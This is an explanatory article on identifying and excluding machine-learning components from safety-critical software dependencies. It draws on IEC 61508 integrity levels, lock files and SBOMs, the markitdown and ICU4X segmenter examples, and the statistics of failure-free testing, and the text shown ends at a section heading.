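# Detecting and excluding machine-learning components in safety-critical software dependencies

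## Safety-critical software, its dependencies and machine learning

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It shuts down chemical plants, keeps trains apart, controls anti-lock brakes and limits the dose from radiotherapy machines. Most teams build it partly from ready-made packages for logging, arithmetic or communication, and those packages depend on further packages, often by authors the team has never heard of.

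Some of these packages contain machine learning. A library that reads the text in a photograph or identifies a file's type may rely on a trained model that is installed with the library. Such a model is a *learned component*, a part of a program whose run-time behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that people wrote. Some cases are borderline, such as a single alarm threshold tuned on old measurements. Many engineers want to keep learned components out of software that protects people, and some also want to keep them out of *governance software*, which decides, enforces or records what people or other systems may do. To exclude these components, engineers first have to know what the software contains.

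### Safety functions and their grades

The main standard in this field is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In a basic guide to it, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". For example, heat-resistant insulation makes an electric motor safer, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power when they overheat is functional safety, because it protects the motor only if it acts at the right moment, which it can fail to do.

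What such a system has to do is its *safety function*: a function that brings or keeps a system in a safe state. Take an invented chemical plant with a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, a programmable controller compares it with a limit, and a shutdown valve cuts off the feed. The safety function is that the valve closes within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. (The figures come from a worked example by IEC (2022), in which the valve opens to relieve the vessel instead.)

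The requirement for a safety function also specifies how often the function may fail. Engineers determine what the function must do by analyzing the hazards, and how often it may fail by assessing the risk. IEC 61508 expresses the allowed failure rate as a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The level applies to a function, not to a device, and every part that the function needs, from the sensor to the valve, must meet it.

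For functions that run continuously, or that a plant needs at least once a year, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to do its job. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a compendium for her students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the ranges below. The last column converts each upper limit into years of running, at 8,760 hours a year.

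| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as running time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | one failure in about 11,400 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | one failure in about 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | one failure in about 114 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | one failure in about 11 years |

An emergency shutdown may go unused for years. For functions that a plant needs less than once a year, engineers use a different measure, the probability that the function fails when needed. For SIL 2, that probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. IEC's vessel needs SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150, so its valve may fail at most once in 150 demands. The invented vessel has the same target.

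It is less obvious how a failure rate could apply to a program, since programs do not wear out. IEC separates random hardware failures, in which a part degrades, from systematic failures, which result from human mistakes such as a wrong specification, a programming error or a careless modification. It cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them and a change after commissioning in another 20%. Software faults are systematic, and it is impractical to run a program for a century to count them.

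In practice, a SIL mainly sets requirements for how software is developed. Lundteigen explains that a higher level brings stricter requirements for the design of the software, the procedures and the tools. A package from a public registry may have met none of these requirements, whether or not it contains a learned component. Some of the problems with learned components are therefore common to all third-party code, and it helps to separate them from the problems specific to machine learning.

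Engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s, when programmable controllers arrived as an alternative to the electromechanical relays then used for safety logic. As Lundteigen recounts, many specialists found software less transparent than wiring, harder to verify and too easy to change, and they worried that faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, grew out of efforts to use the new technology safely. The current edition dates from 2010 and, on her reading, does not permit artificial intelligence. For the third edition, Genorma's catalogue entry for the first part, *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication for early 2027.

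### Packages, lock files and bills of materials

A package is a bundle of code that its authors publish for others to reuse, usually in a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The packages that a team chooses for its program are the program's *direct dependencies*. Any other packages that those need, directly or through other packages, are its *transitive dependencies*. Together they form the *dependency tree*.

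Developers list only the direct dependencies, in a file called a *manifest*, and often allow a range of versions for each. A package manager, the tool that downloads and installs packages, then chooses compatible versions. Most package managers record the result in a *lock file*, which holds the exact version of every package, direct and transitive. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) shows both files for a JavaScript project named modelina. The manifest allows version 11.1.0 of a parser or any later release in the 11 series. The lock file records version 11.1.1, a checksum for verifying the download, and another package that the parser needs. The lock file is therefore the place to look for packages that nobody on the team chose.

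Software can have many transitive dependencies, even though direct dependencies are few in most languages. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) gives a mean of 4.2 direct dependencies per project for PyPI, 5.4 for Maven (Java) and 13.7 for Cargo (Rust), but 30.9 for npm. *PyPitfall* (2025), a survey of 378,573 Python packages, found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies. The transitive figure counts a package each time it appears in the tree, so the number of different packages is smaller. Even so, the plant's software could easily have the roughly 200 packages assumed here.

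A lock file covers what one package manager installed, but a product may combine several languages and include components that no package manager handled. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is meant to cover more. It is a machine-readable list of a product's software components that a supplier can give to a customer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad revised their SBOM baseline in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence and checksum, and its relationship to the components that include it. The list should include transitive dependencies. The SPDX and CycloneDX formats are widely used.

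CISA's baseline allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, so on a plain reading a supplier could omit it and still meet the minimum, although CISA adds that AI software may need further elements. CISA also wants customers to be able to conclude that a newly reported vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is missing from the SBOM. That conclusion would be risky for a model, since the supplier may have left it out.

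### How a trained model gets into a package

Suppose developers want a program to read the digits in photographs of gauges. Rules for what a 7 looks like would probably be too hard to write, so they collect many photographs, each with the correct reading, and choose a formula f with many adjustable parameters w. For a photograph x, the program computes f(x; w). At first the parameters are arbitrary, so the answers are useless.

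Training changes the parameters. An algorithm runs the examples through the formula, measures how far each answer is from the correct one, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In symbols, with n examples xᵢ, correct answers yᵢ and a measure of error L, it looks for the w that makes

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

as small as it can. The developers keep some photographs back and use them afterwards to test how the model does on pictures that played no part in training. Once they are satisfied, they save the parameters and ship them.

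Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, describe the same sequence and list "indirect implementation of specification" among its typical challenges. The vessel's controller implements its specification directly, in a line such as "if the pressure is 2.6 bar or more, close the valve". An engineer can find the 2.6, trace it to the hazard analysis and check that it is right. The gauge reader has no such line. Its developers expressed what they wanted only through the photographs and correct answers they chose, and no single parameter has a meaning that a reviewer could look up.

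The saved parameters are the model's *weights*. To use them, a program needs an *inference runtime*, a library that loads a trained model and computes its output for new input. ONNX Runtime and LiteRT are two common ones. The runtime itself does not contain a model.

Runtime and weights can therefore be distributed together or separately, and real packages do both. Magika, Google's tool for identifying file types, includes a model. PyPI's *Magika Python Package* describes a model of a few megabytes, trained and evaluated on about 100 million samples from more than 200 content types, with an average accuracy of about 99% on the developers' own test set. Google's metadata for version 0.6.3 lists ONNX Runtime as a required dependency.

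mdkit, a document library for Rust, works the other way. According to Docs.rs' *mdkit 0.7.4*, one of its features for reading text in images needs the ONNX Runtime library plus three model files, which the developer has to download and supply. An optional setting fetches the runtime during the build or at first use. The three model files are not packages at all, so a lock file won't list them.

### The pressure-vessel software

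The plant in the example runs two programs. The emergency-shutdown controller reads the pressure sensors and closes the valve. It is small and uses only a few packages. The operator display shows pressure trends, alarms and written procedures to the people in the control room, and it uses most of the roughly 200 packages.

Now suppose that the display's developers want operators to be able to read the suppliers' manuals on the same screen. The manuals come as Word files, PDFs and web pages, so a developer adds markitdown, a Microsoft package that converts documents to text. Here is a small part of the resulting tree:

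```
operator-display
├── trend-charts             draws the pressure curves
│   └── numpy
├── controller-link          reads values from the controller
└── markitdown               converts documents to text
    ├── beautifulsoup4
    ├── charset-normalizer
    └── magika               identifies file types; has a trained model
        ├── click
        ├── numpy
        └── onnxruntime      inference runtime
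```

The display and its first two packages are invented, but markitdown and everything below it in the chain are real. The metadata that Adam Fourney of Microsoft publishes with markitdown 0.1.6 lists magika as a requirement, and Mintlify's *optional dependencies*, a documentation page for the converter, lists it among the packages that are "always installed", so declining all the optional extras would not have excluded it. The developer wanted to extract text from documents but also installed a neural network, through a package that the display's manifest does not name. At least one person seems to have objected to the requirement, because PyPI also carries a variant of the converter named *markitdown no magika*.

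The model is in the display, not the controller, and only helps decide how to convert a manual. If it gets a file type wrong, an operator sees a garbled page or no page, but the valve still closes at 2.6 bar.

The display may also be part of the safety function. The IEC counts any critical action by a human operator as part of a safety-related system, and its examples of such systems include decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety. An operator who uses a procedure on that screen to decide whether to shut the plant down by hand is relying on the software that put it there. When one system carries out several safety functions at different levels, the requirements of the highest level apply to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. This is a good reason to keep the controller small and the document converter separate from it.

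The plant's engineers need to decide whether a learned component should be in the controller, in the display or in neither, and their reasons may differ between the two programs. They also need a way to tell whether one is there. Reading 200 package names will turn up onnxruntime, if the reader recognises it, but not a model file that somebody copied in by hand. Finally, they need to decide who may add one. In the example, the maintainers of markitdown did so with one line in their own manifest, and nobody at the plant had a say.

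## What counts as a learned component

The plant's engineers need a definition they can apply to a package somebody else wrote. The rough distinction so far, between fitted parameters and hand-written rules, is enough to tell the gauge reader from the shutdown controller, but it is less helpful for a calibrated sensor or a table of numbers that an optimiser computed.

A *parameter* is any stored value that a program uses to work out its output, such as a weight, a threshold, a coefficient or an entry in a table. *Fitting* a parameter means letting an algorithm choose its value so as to reduce an error measured over examples. The examples can be sensor readings, texts that people have labelled or the output of another program. A reviewer can then ask three questions about any component:

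1. Which parameters affect what it does at run time?
2. Did an algorithm fit any of them to data?
3. Can a reviewer trace each fitted parameter to a written requirement?

A component is learned if it has at least one fitted parameter that affects its behaviour and that nobody can trace in this way.

Tracing a parameter means finding a document that explains what its value stands for and which values would be acceptable, so that someone could check that value alone and find it wrong. The controller's limit of 2.6 bar is traceable because a limit of 3.6 bar would contradict the hazard analysis. The gauge reader's developers may require it to get 99% of digits right, but its individual weights are still untraceable, because that requirement applies to all of them together and nobody could use it to show that a particular weight should be 0.3 instead of 0.2.

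Without the third question, the definition would include every calibrated instrument in the plant. The drawback of including it is that the answer depends partly on what has been documented. For example, an alarm threshold that an engineer tuned on old measurements represents a pressure, and a reviewer can compare it with the trip limit. It is therefore not a learned component if somebody has written down what it has to achieve. If nobody has, it counts as a learned component, and the sensible response is usually to write the missing requirement.

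*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang et al., 2025) defines its subject as dependencies whose behaviour comes from learned parameters rather than explicit source code. Separately, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses technology classes to distinguish how far existing safety standards can apply to such components.

### Fixed weights and learning in service

Most models that come with packages have fixed weights, so every copy of a release computes the same function f(x; w) until somebody installs another release. A model that learns in service goes on changing w while the program runs. After each new example x with correct answer y, it might apply

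w ← w − η ∇L(f(x; w), y)

where ∇L points in the direction in which the error L grows fastest and η is a small step size. This is the training step of the gauge reader, moved from the developers' office to the plant.

A component is learned whether its weights are fixed or keep updating in use, but the evidence about it differs. If the weights are fixed, the engineers' tests apply to the model that runs. If the model has been updating itself for a month, they tested an earlier version, and two copies that started out identical may now give different outputs. A checksum on the weights also can't distinguish tampering from normal updates. Even fixed weights can change between releases. A manifest that allows a range of versions can bring in a retrained model under the same package name, which is one more reason to pin the version in a lock file.

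A program can also adapt without containing a learned component. Suppose the display resets its warning band every Monday to the average of last week's pressures, plus or minus three standard deviations. The limits come from data and change in service, but a written rule determines them, and anyone with last week's log can check them. The engineers may still dislike this design, because if pressure rose slowly, the band would rise too.

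### ICU4X and its neural network for line breaks

A display can break a long English message into lines at the spaces. Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese generally have no spaces between words, so the software has to work out where the words end. ICU4X, a Unicode Consortium library for handling languages, dates and number formats, includes a *segmenter* that does this. Unicode's *ICU4X 2.2 released!* (2026) lists Firefox, Chrome and core Android among the library's users. Suppose the pressure vessel is in Thailand and the display uses ICU4X to fit alarm messages into their boxes.

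For these four languages, the segmenter can either look words up in a dictionary or use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. According to ICU4X's *LineSegmenter* documentation, the LSTM takes up less space than the dictionary but runs more slowly.

The *constructor*, the function that a developer calls to set up the segmenter, determines which method a program uses. The automatic one, `new_auto`, currently uses the LSTM when it is available, though this is "subject to change" according to the page. For word breaks, according to ICU4X's reference for version 2.1, it uses the LSTM for Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai, and a dictionary for Chinese and Japanese. A developer who doesn't want the network can call `new_dictionary`, or `new_for_non_complex_scripts`, which does not support the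 four LSTM languages. But the examples for line and word breaks in ICU4X's *icu_segmenter 2.3.0* use `new_auto`, so a developer who copies them gets the LSTM. The feature flag that compiles it in was also on by default in *icu_segmenter 2.1.1*.

The whole computation fits in one short source file. In an older version, ICU4X's *icu_segmenter/complex/lstm/mod.rs*, it goes as follows. The program replaces each character, or each cluster that readers see as one character, with a list of numbers. It then goes through the text backwards and forwards, which gives two memories for each position, h₁ from the forward pass and h₂ from the backward pass. From these it computes four scores,

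s = A h₁ + B h₂ + b

for the possibilities that the character begins a word, is inside one, ends one or is a word by itself. If "ends a word" has the highest score, the program puts a break after the character. The lists of numbers, the matrices A and B, the vector b and further matrices inside the two passes are the weights. The memories start from zero with each new text and the weights never change, so this is a fixed model in spite of its memory.

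The file does all of this in plain Rust, using multiplication, addition and two standard mathematical functions, and imports no machine-learning framework or inference runtime. In the manifest of ICU4X's *icu_segmenter 1.5.0*, also an older version, the LSTM feature adds only one package, a maths library called core_maths. The weights are hard-coded in a companion package, ICU4X's *icu_segmenter_data*, alongside the dictionaries. An engineer reading the list of package names would see no sign of a neural network.

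The models are tiny. *LSTM-based Model for Word Segmentation* (Farhoodi, 2020) describes training Thai and Burmese models for Unicode and compares them with the existing algorithm in ICU, the older library. The table shows Farhoodi's medium-sized models. The F1 score combines missed and wrongly marked words into one figure, where 100 is perfect. The test texts are a set from Google that he did not use for training.

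| Language and method | Size | F1 on Google's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Thai, LSTM | 27 KB | 82.8 |
| Thai, existing ICU algorithm | 126 KB | 81.9 |
| Burmese, LSTM | 30 KB | 90.5 |
| Burmese, existing ICU algorithm | 254 KB | 92.4 |

The full list by Farhoodi, in *Model Specifications*, has 14 models of between 10 and 125 kilobytes. One of them, a Thai model of 36 kilobytes, also appears among the test files of ICU4X's *icu_segmenter 0.7.0*. It uses 40 numbers per character and 27 memory units in each direction. With the matrix shapes in the older source file, that makes

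2 × 4 × 27 × (40 + 27 + 1) + 2 × 4 × 27 + 4 = 14,908

weights, not counting the lists for the characters. That source file stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which comes to about 60 kilobytes, so the models inside the package may be larger than Farhoodi's figures. Even so, they would be smaller than most photographs.

The LSTM is a learned component by this test. Its weights affect where Thai lines break, an algorithm fitted them to novels, news, encyclopedia entries and articles in which people had marked the words by hand, and none of the 14,908 weights can be explained by a requirement. The dictionary is not a learned component, because a Thai speaker can look at any entry and decide whether it is a word. Using the dictionary would make the plant's program larger and, on Farhoodi's figures for Thai, its line breaks slightly worse.

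ICU4X's *icu_segmenter 2.2.0* chooses a method according to the language of each stretch of text, so an English message never reaches the LSTM. A reviewer should still count the LSTM as a learned component if the program as built can use it, since one Thai message is enough to do so. The output may not show whether the LSTM was used, because in an automated test in the same file, the LSTM and the dictionary split a short Thai phrase in exactly the same places.

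The answer may also change with an upgrade. Unicode added two experimental learned segmenters in ICU4X 2.2, one for Chinese and one for Thai, and the change log for 2.3 lists further experimental models for Thai. `new_auto` currently uses a dictionary for Chinese. *No Spaces?* (Carr, 2025), the abstract of a conference talk, reports that the newer kinds of model are more accurate and smaller, so the developers have good reasons to adopt them. A team that relies on `new_auto` would have to repeat the test for each release.

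### Harder cases

The ICU4X case is clear once a reviewer has found the weights. The cases below are harder, and a team could reasonably classify some of them differently. A dash means the question does not apply.

| Case | Parameters affect behaviour | Fitted to data | Traceable one by one | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference runtime without a model | no | – | – | no |
| Straight-line sensor calibration | yes | yes | yes | no |
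| ACAS X table | yes | no | – | no |
| Neural network that copies the table | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AlphaDev's sorting code | no | – | – | no |
| Code from an AI assistant | yes, if it has constants | normally no | – | normally no |
| Model on a remote server | yes | yes | no | yes |

An inference runtime without a model, such as ONNX Runtime by itself, is not a learned component, because it is ordinary code that people wrote and has nothing to compute until somebody gives it a model. A stricter definition would include runtimes because they have hardly any purpose other than running models, but it would produce false alarms for programs that install a runtime and never load a model. However, a team that ignores runtimes could miss a model that arrives later as a separate file, as happens with the document library mdkit. The reasonable course is to treat a runtime as a reason to look for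 a model.

**A calibration curve.** The plant's pressure sensor gives a voltage V, and the controller has to convert it to a pressure p. A technician applies known pressures of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 bar and reads 0.50, 1.51, 2.49, 3.50 and 4.50 volts. (The figures are invented.) Least squares then finds the line p = a + bV that minimises the sum of the squared errors:

p ≈ −0.502 + 1.001 V

Fitting this line to data is the same in principle as training a neural network, but the definition excludes the line because an engineer can interpret both numbers. The slope b is the pressure per volt. The sensor's data sheet would give a range for it, and a technician would notice if it were 1.3. The other number, a, corrects for the voltage at zero pressure. A requirement could allow an error of 0.02 bar, and the line is off by at most about 0.01 bar at the five points.

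Without the third question, this sensor and most others would count as learned components, and an exclusion rule that forbids calibration would make the plant less safe. But a team shouldn't exempt everything called calibration. If a supplier corrects for temperature, age and vibration with a formula of 200 coefficients, and can say only that the formula works, the formula is a learned component.

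**The ACAS X table and a network that copies it.** ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. The versions for airliners advise the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers wrote down a model of how aircraft move, with probabilities, and a set of costs: a very high one for a collision and lower ones for needless alerts and changes of advice. A computer then worked out the expected cost of each possible advisory a in each situation s. In simplified form,

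Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, the sum runs over all s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available then. The results fill a very large table, which the system consults in flight.

Although no person chose the table's entries, the definition excludes the table because the computer derived them from a written model and written costs and did not fit them to examples. Each entry is the expected cost of one piece of advice in one situation, and a reviewer can recompute it from the entries for the situations that may follow.

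No single weight in a neural network has a correct value, because training from a different random start would probably give quite different weights that work about as well. If the developers keep the data and the settings, they can retrain the network and get the same weights, but this only shows that the procedure is repeatable.

A stricter definition, covering all parameters that an algorithm chose, would include the table. It would also include filter coefficients and controller settings from standard design software, so most control systems would fail a check for learned components. Leaving the table out also carries a risk. If the designers' assumption about how fast pilots respond is wrong, the mistake affects many entries, and a search for learned components won't reveal it. The table therefore needs thorough checking even if it isn't classed as learned.

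For the drone version, the table takes up gigabytes, and researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it in a few megabytes. Such a network is a learned component because it is trained on examples, in this case the table's entries, and its weights have no individual meaning. Unlike with photographs of gauges, engineers can compare the network with the correct answer at every point in the table. Farhoodi's Burmese model is a reason not to exempt networks trained on the output of approved rules. He ran ICU's algorithm on Burmese texts in which nobody had marked the words, and trained the LSTM on the result. The copy scored 90.5 on Google's texts and the original 92.4. That difference hardly matters for line breaks, but in a collision-avoidance system engineers would need to know where the copy differs from the original.

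In 2023 Google DeepMind published AlphaDev, a system that used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to search for faster sorting code. It built routines one processor instruction at a time and was rewarded when they were correct and fast. Engineers added some of its routines for very short lists to a widely used C++ standard library. These routines are not learned components, because they are ordinary code that runs without AlphaDev's neural network. They are also easy to check. For example, three items can be in only 13 relative orders, counting ties, so a reviewer can test them all.

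A definition based on origin would flag these routines and any program that uses that library to sort. Few teams could act on such a warning, and it would reveal little about the risk.

The form of the code doesn't settle whether a component is learned. Some tools turn a trained decision tree into a long chain of if-statements, with conditions such as "if vibration is above 0.417". A training algorithm set the 0.417. If nobody can explain why it isn't 0.5, the chain is a learned component, even if it looks like handwritten rules. A definition that covered only neural networks, or only model files, would miss it.

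Code that an AI assistant writes is not a learned component unless it calls a model or contains fitted numbers that the assistant copied in. If an assistant writes "if the pressure is 2.6 bar or more, close the valve", the program behaves exactly as it would if an engineer had typed the line, and the assistant's weights play no part when it runs. Taken literally, "rules that people wrote" would exclude this code, but the phrase is meant to cover rules that people can read.

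A team may have good reasons to restrict AI coding assistants, which can produce plausible code with subtle mistakes. A constant with no requirement behind it, for example, is a defect whoever wrote it. Such a restriction governs how people develop software, and the team can enforce it through its own reviews and records. But the code in a package from a public registry seldom reveals whether an assistant helped write it. If the definition of a learned component included AI-assisted code, reviewers would have to guess, and they could wrongly exclude some packages and wrongly accept others. The definition could also exclude a large part of the packages now being written.

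The test treats anything whose output the program uses at run time as part of the program, so a model it calls on a remote server is a learned component. Suppose the display sends foreign-language procedures to a translation service over the internet. The plant installs no weights or runtime, only a small package that sends and receives text, but the operator still reads a model's output. A definition limited to installed files would miss this model, even though the plant has less control over it than over a local one, because the service's owner can replace it without any change to the plant's lock file.

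For other services, a reviewer may be unable to answer the questions. A weather forecast could come from equations of physics, a trained model or a mixture of both, and the data looks the same in each case. The display may need several remote services, so counting every one as learned would cause many false alarms there. The same rule would cause few problems in the shutdown controller, because a program that closes a valve within two seconds should not be waiting for the internet. For the display, the engineers can ask the supplier whether a service is learned and treat it as learned until they get an answer.

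## The case for keeping learned components out of safety functions

Suppose a supplier offers the plant a neural network to replace the fixed limit of 2.6 bar. The network reads pressure, temperature and flow, predicts whether the pressure is about to become dangerous, and would close the valve a few seconds earlier than the present rule does. The supplier trained it on five years of plant logs and found no mistakes in its own tests. The engineers could still refuse it, on the following argument:

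1. People should rely on a safety function only after its developers have shown that it fails rarely enough.
2. For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from tracing requirements into the code and examining the code.
3. Developers cannot yet trace or examine a learned component in this way.
4. Testing cannot make up for the missing evidence.

If all four statements are true, the network should stay out of the shutdown controller even if it works perfectly, because nobody can show that it does.

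Few engineers dispute that developers have to show safety in advance. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide by engineers from several industries, published by Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends precaution under uncertainty where the consequences can be severe. But precaution does harm if it keeps out something that would have prevented accidents. The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, expects the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications to keep sharply limiting the technology's economic benefits. How much is lost by excluding a learned component depends on the alternative, and the plant already has a rule that works.

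Most of the disagreement is about whether developers can examine a learned component. In April, CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment to its railway software standard EN 50716. The draft, *Railway Applications - Requirements for software development* (2026), lists four challenges that the committee is not yet confident can be solved with techniques that exist or are under development. They concern the training data, verifying the trained software, validating what it learned, and adversarial inputs together with missing causality. The amendment offers guidance and adds no technical requirements.

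### Completeness of the training data

According to CENELEC, training data must cover enough cases that a situation missing from the data is sufficiently unlikely to occur in practice. This is hard for safety functions because the situations that matter are rare. The plant's five years of logs might contain millions of normal readings and four dangerous pressure rises. A US National Academies committee explains in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that learning methods tend to achieve a low average error by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones.

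The supplier could simulate thousands of dangerous pressure rises. This would help, but the network would also learn the simulator's errors, and its performance may drop on real data.

A better objection is that written specifications are also incomplete, and inadequate specifications were the largest single cause of incidents in the British study. However, an engineer can tell from a written rule what it will do in a situation nobody foresaw. The present controller closes the valve at 3 bar, whatever the temperature and flow. The network's output for an unfamiliar combination of readings depends on how its fitted formula extrapolates beyond the training data.

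Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by testing every input. A network that used only the current values from three instruments, each with 100 distinguishable levels, would have a million possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. If the network instead used the last minute of readings, one per second, it would take in 180 values and have 10³⁶⁰ possible inputs, too many to test.

### Verification of the trained software

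For ordinary code, engineers measure how much of the program their tests run. Tests at 1 bar and 3 bar cover both outcomes of "if the pressure is 2.6 bar or more, close the valve". Engineers also use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for faults that the tests missed.

Coverage is a weak measure of testing for a typical neural network, because nearly all the weights take part in every calculation. One test can execute the whole program and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input. CENELEC describes the structure of trained software as neither visible nor analysable, which would rule out static analysis too.

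The main difficulty with learned components is that nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Anyone can open the file that holds the weights, and for small networks there are tools that prove properties of the output without running individual tests, but neither provides that trace.

Ladkin (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. He considers standard verification suitable for most software based on symbolic AI, such as automated logical reasoning, but not for software based on machine learning. This supports a rule about learned components rather than about everything sold as AI.

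A weaker argument for exclusion is that safety software must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A network with fixed weights can be just as deterministic as the 2.6 bar rule. IET describes determinism as a traditional basis for safety arguments, but getting the same answer from a repeated test doesn't make a network's behaviour easier to foresee. The behaviour is hard to foresee because the formula is complicated.

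### Validation that the network learned the right function

A network can do well in tests for the wrong reason. The National Academies give the example of a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Similarly, if operators at the plant usually opened a drain before a pressure rise, the network might have learned to react to the drain, and it would miss a rise that occurred with the drain shut.

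Testing on logs held back from training may not reveal this, because they come from the same plant and operators as the training data. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual statistics for a straight-line fit agree to two decimal places for all four, although a straight line suits only one of them. A good score therefore can't establish that the model has the right form.

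Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the background of a picture or the state of the drain, and checking that the answer stays the same. They can also use tools that estimate which inputs influenced a decision. These methods find the shortcuts that somebody thought to test. The National Academies call for better methods and point out that some assumptions about novel situations are impossible to check before a system is in use.

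### Adversarial inputs and missing causality

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers have fooled computer-vision systems with stickers on real objects. The National Academies report that accuracy on RobustBench, which tests image classifiers on adversarial inputs, has not risen much above 70%.

At the plant, someone who can falsify the sensor readings can also defeat the 2.6 bar rule, so a network's vulnerability to false readings seems a weak reason to prefer the rule. But to fool the rule, an attacker has to move the reported pressure across the limit, while a network might give the wrong answer after a change that looks like ordinary sensor noise. This difference matters more for a camera facing a public road than for three instruments wired to a controller in a locked room.

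The network's lack of a causal basis is a problem even without an attacker. The rule rests on a physical cause, since too much pressure can burst the vessel. The network has only found patterns that accompanied dangerous pressure in the logs, and a new raw material or operating procedure could change those patterns. Braband and Schäbe want developers to model the process that produces the data and justify that the model holds in practice. This may be feasible for a pressure vessel, but an engineer who has such a model may no longer need the network.

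### How much failure-free testing can prove

A long enough test may seem to settle all these doubts, since engineers would not need to know what each weight means if the network ran for years without a failure.

Suppose a component fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without such a failure is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the engineers need a test so long that a component with rate λ would pass it at most 5% of the time:

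e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The table applies this to the upper limits for continuously running functions and to the common limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures in airliners.

| Failure rate to show | Example | One copy on test | 1,000 copies on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁵ per hour | SIL 1 | 34 years | 12 days |
| below 10⁻⁶ per hour | SIL 2 | 342 years | 4 months |
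| below 10⁻⁷ per hour | SIL 3 | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| below 10⁻⁸ per hour | SIL 4 | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| below 10⁻⁹ per hour | airliners | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The airliner limit is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the limit would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in 30 years of service. That estimate is for one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

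Testing cannot practically demonstrate the reliability that life-critical software needs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. On average, testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years.

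Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which equals one half when t = t₀. A network that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through another year. An observer who wants much more confidence than this has to get it from somewhere other than the test.

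Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the limit, because testers first fix the faults that show up most often, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This risk may be greater for a learned component, because retraining it to correct one mistake can change any of its weights, and so change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

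The limit is much less severe for a function that a plant rarely needs. The vessel's valve may fail at most once in 150 demands. If each test simulates one demand, the engineers need n tests without a failure such that

(1 − 1/150)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 448

If they allot half of the permitted failures to hardware, as Braband and Schäbe do in an example for SIL 1, the number is about 900. Even the SIL 4 limit for such functions, one failure in 10,000 demands, takes only about 30,000 tests. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception for slow systems that people can test much faster than real time. They excluded it from their conclusions because real-time systems, such as flight controls, process several inputs every second.

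A computer could test the supplier's network on 900 simulated pressure rises in an afternoon. But the calculation is valid only if the simulated rises resemble real ones, with the same mixture of causes, and the plant has four real examples to compare them with.

### The same limit for conventional software

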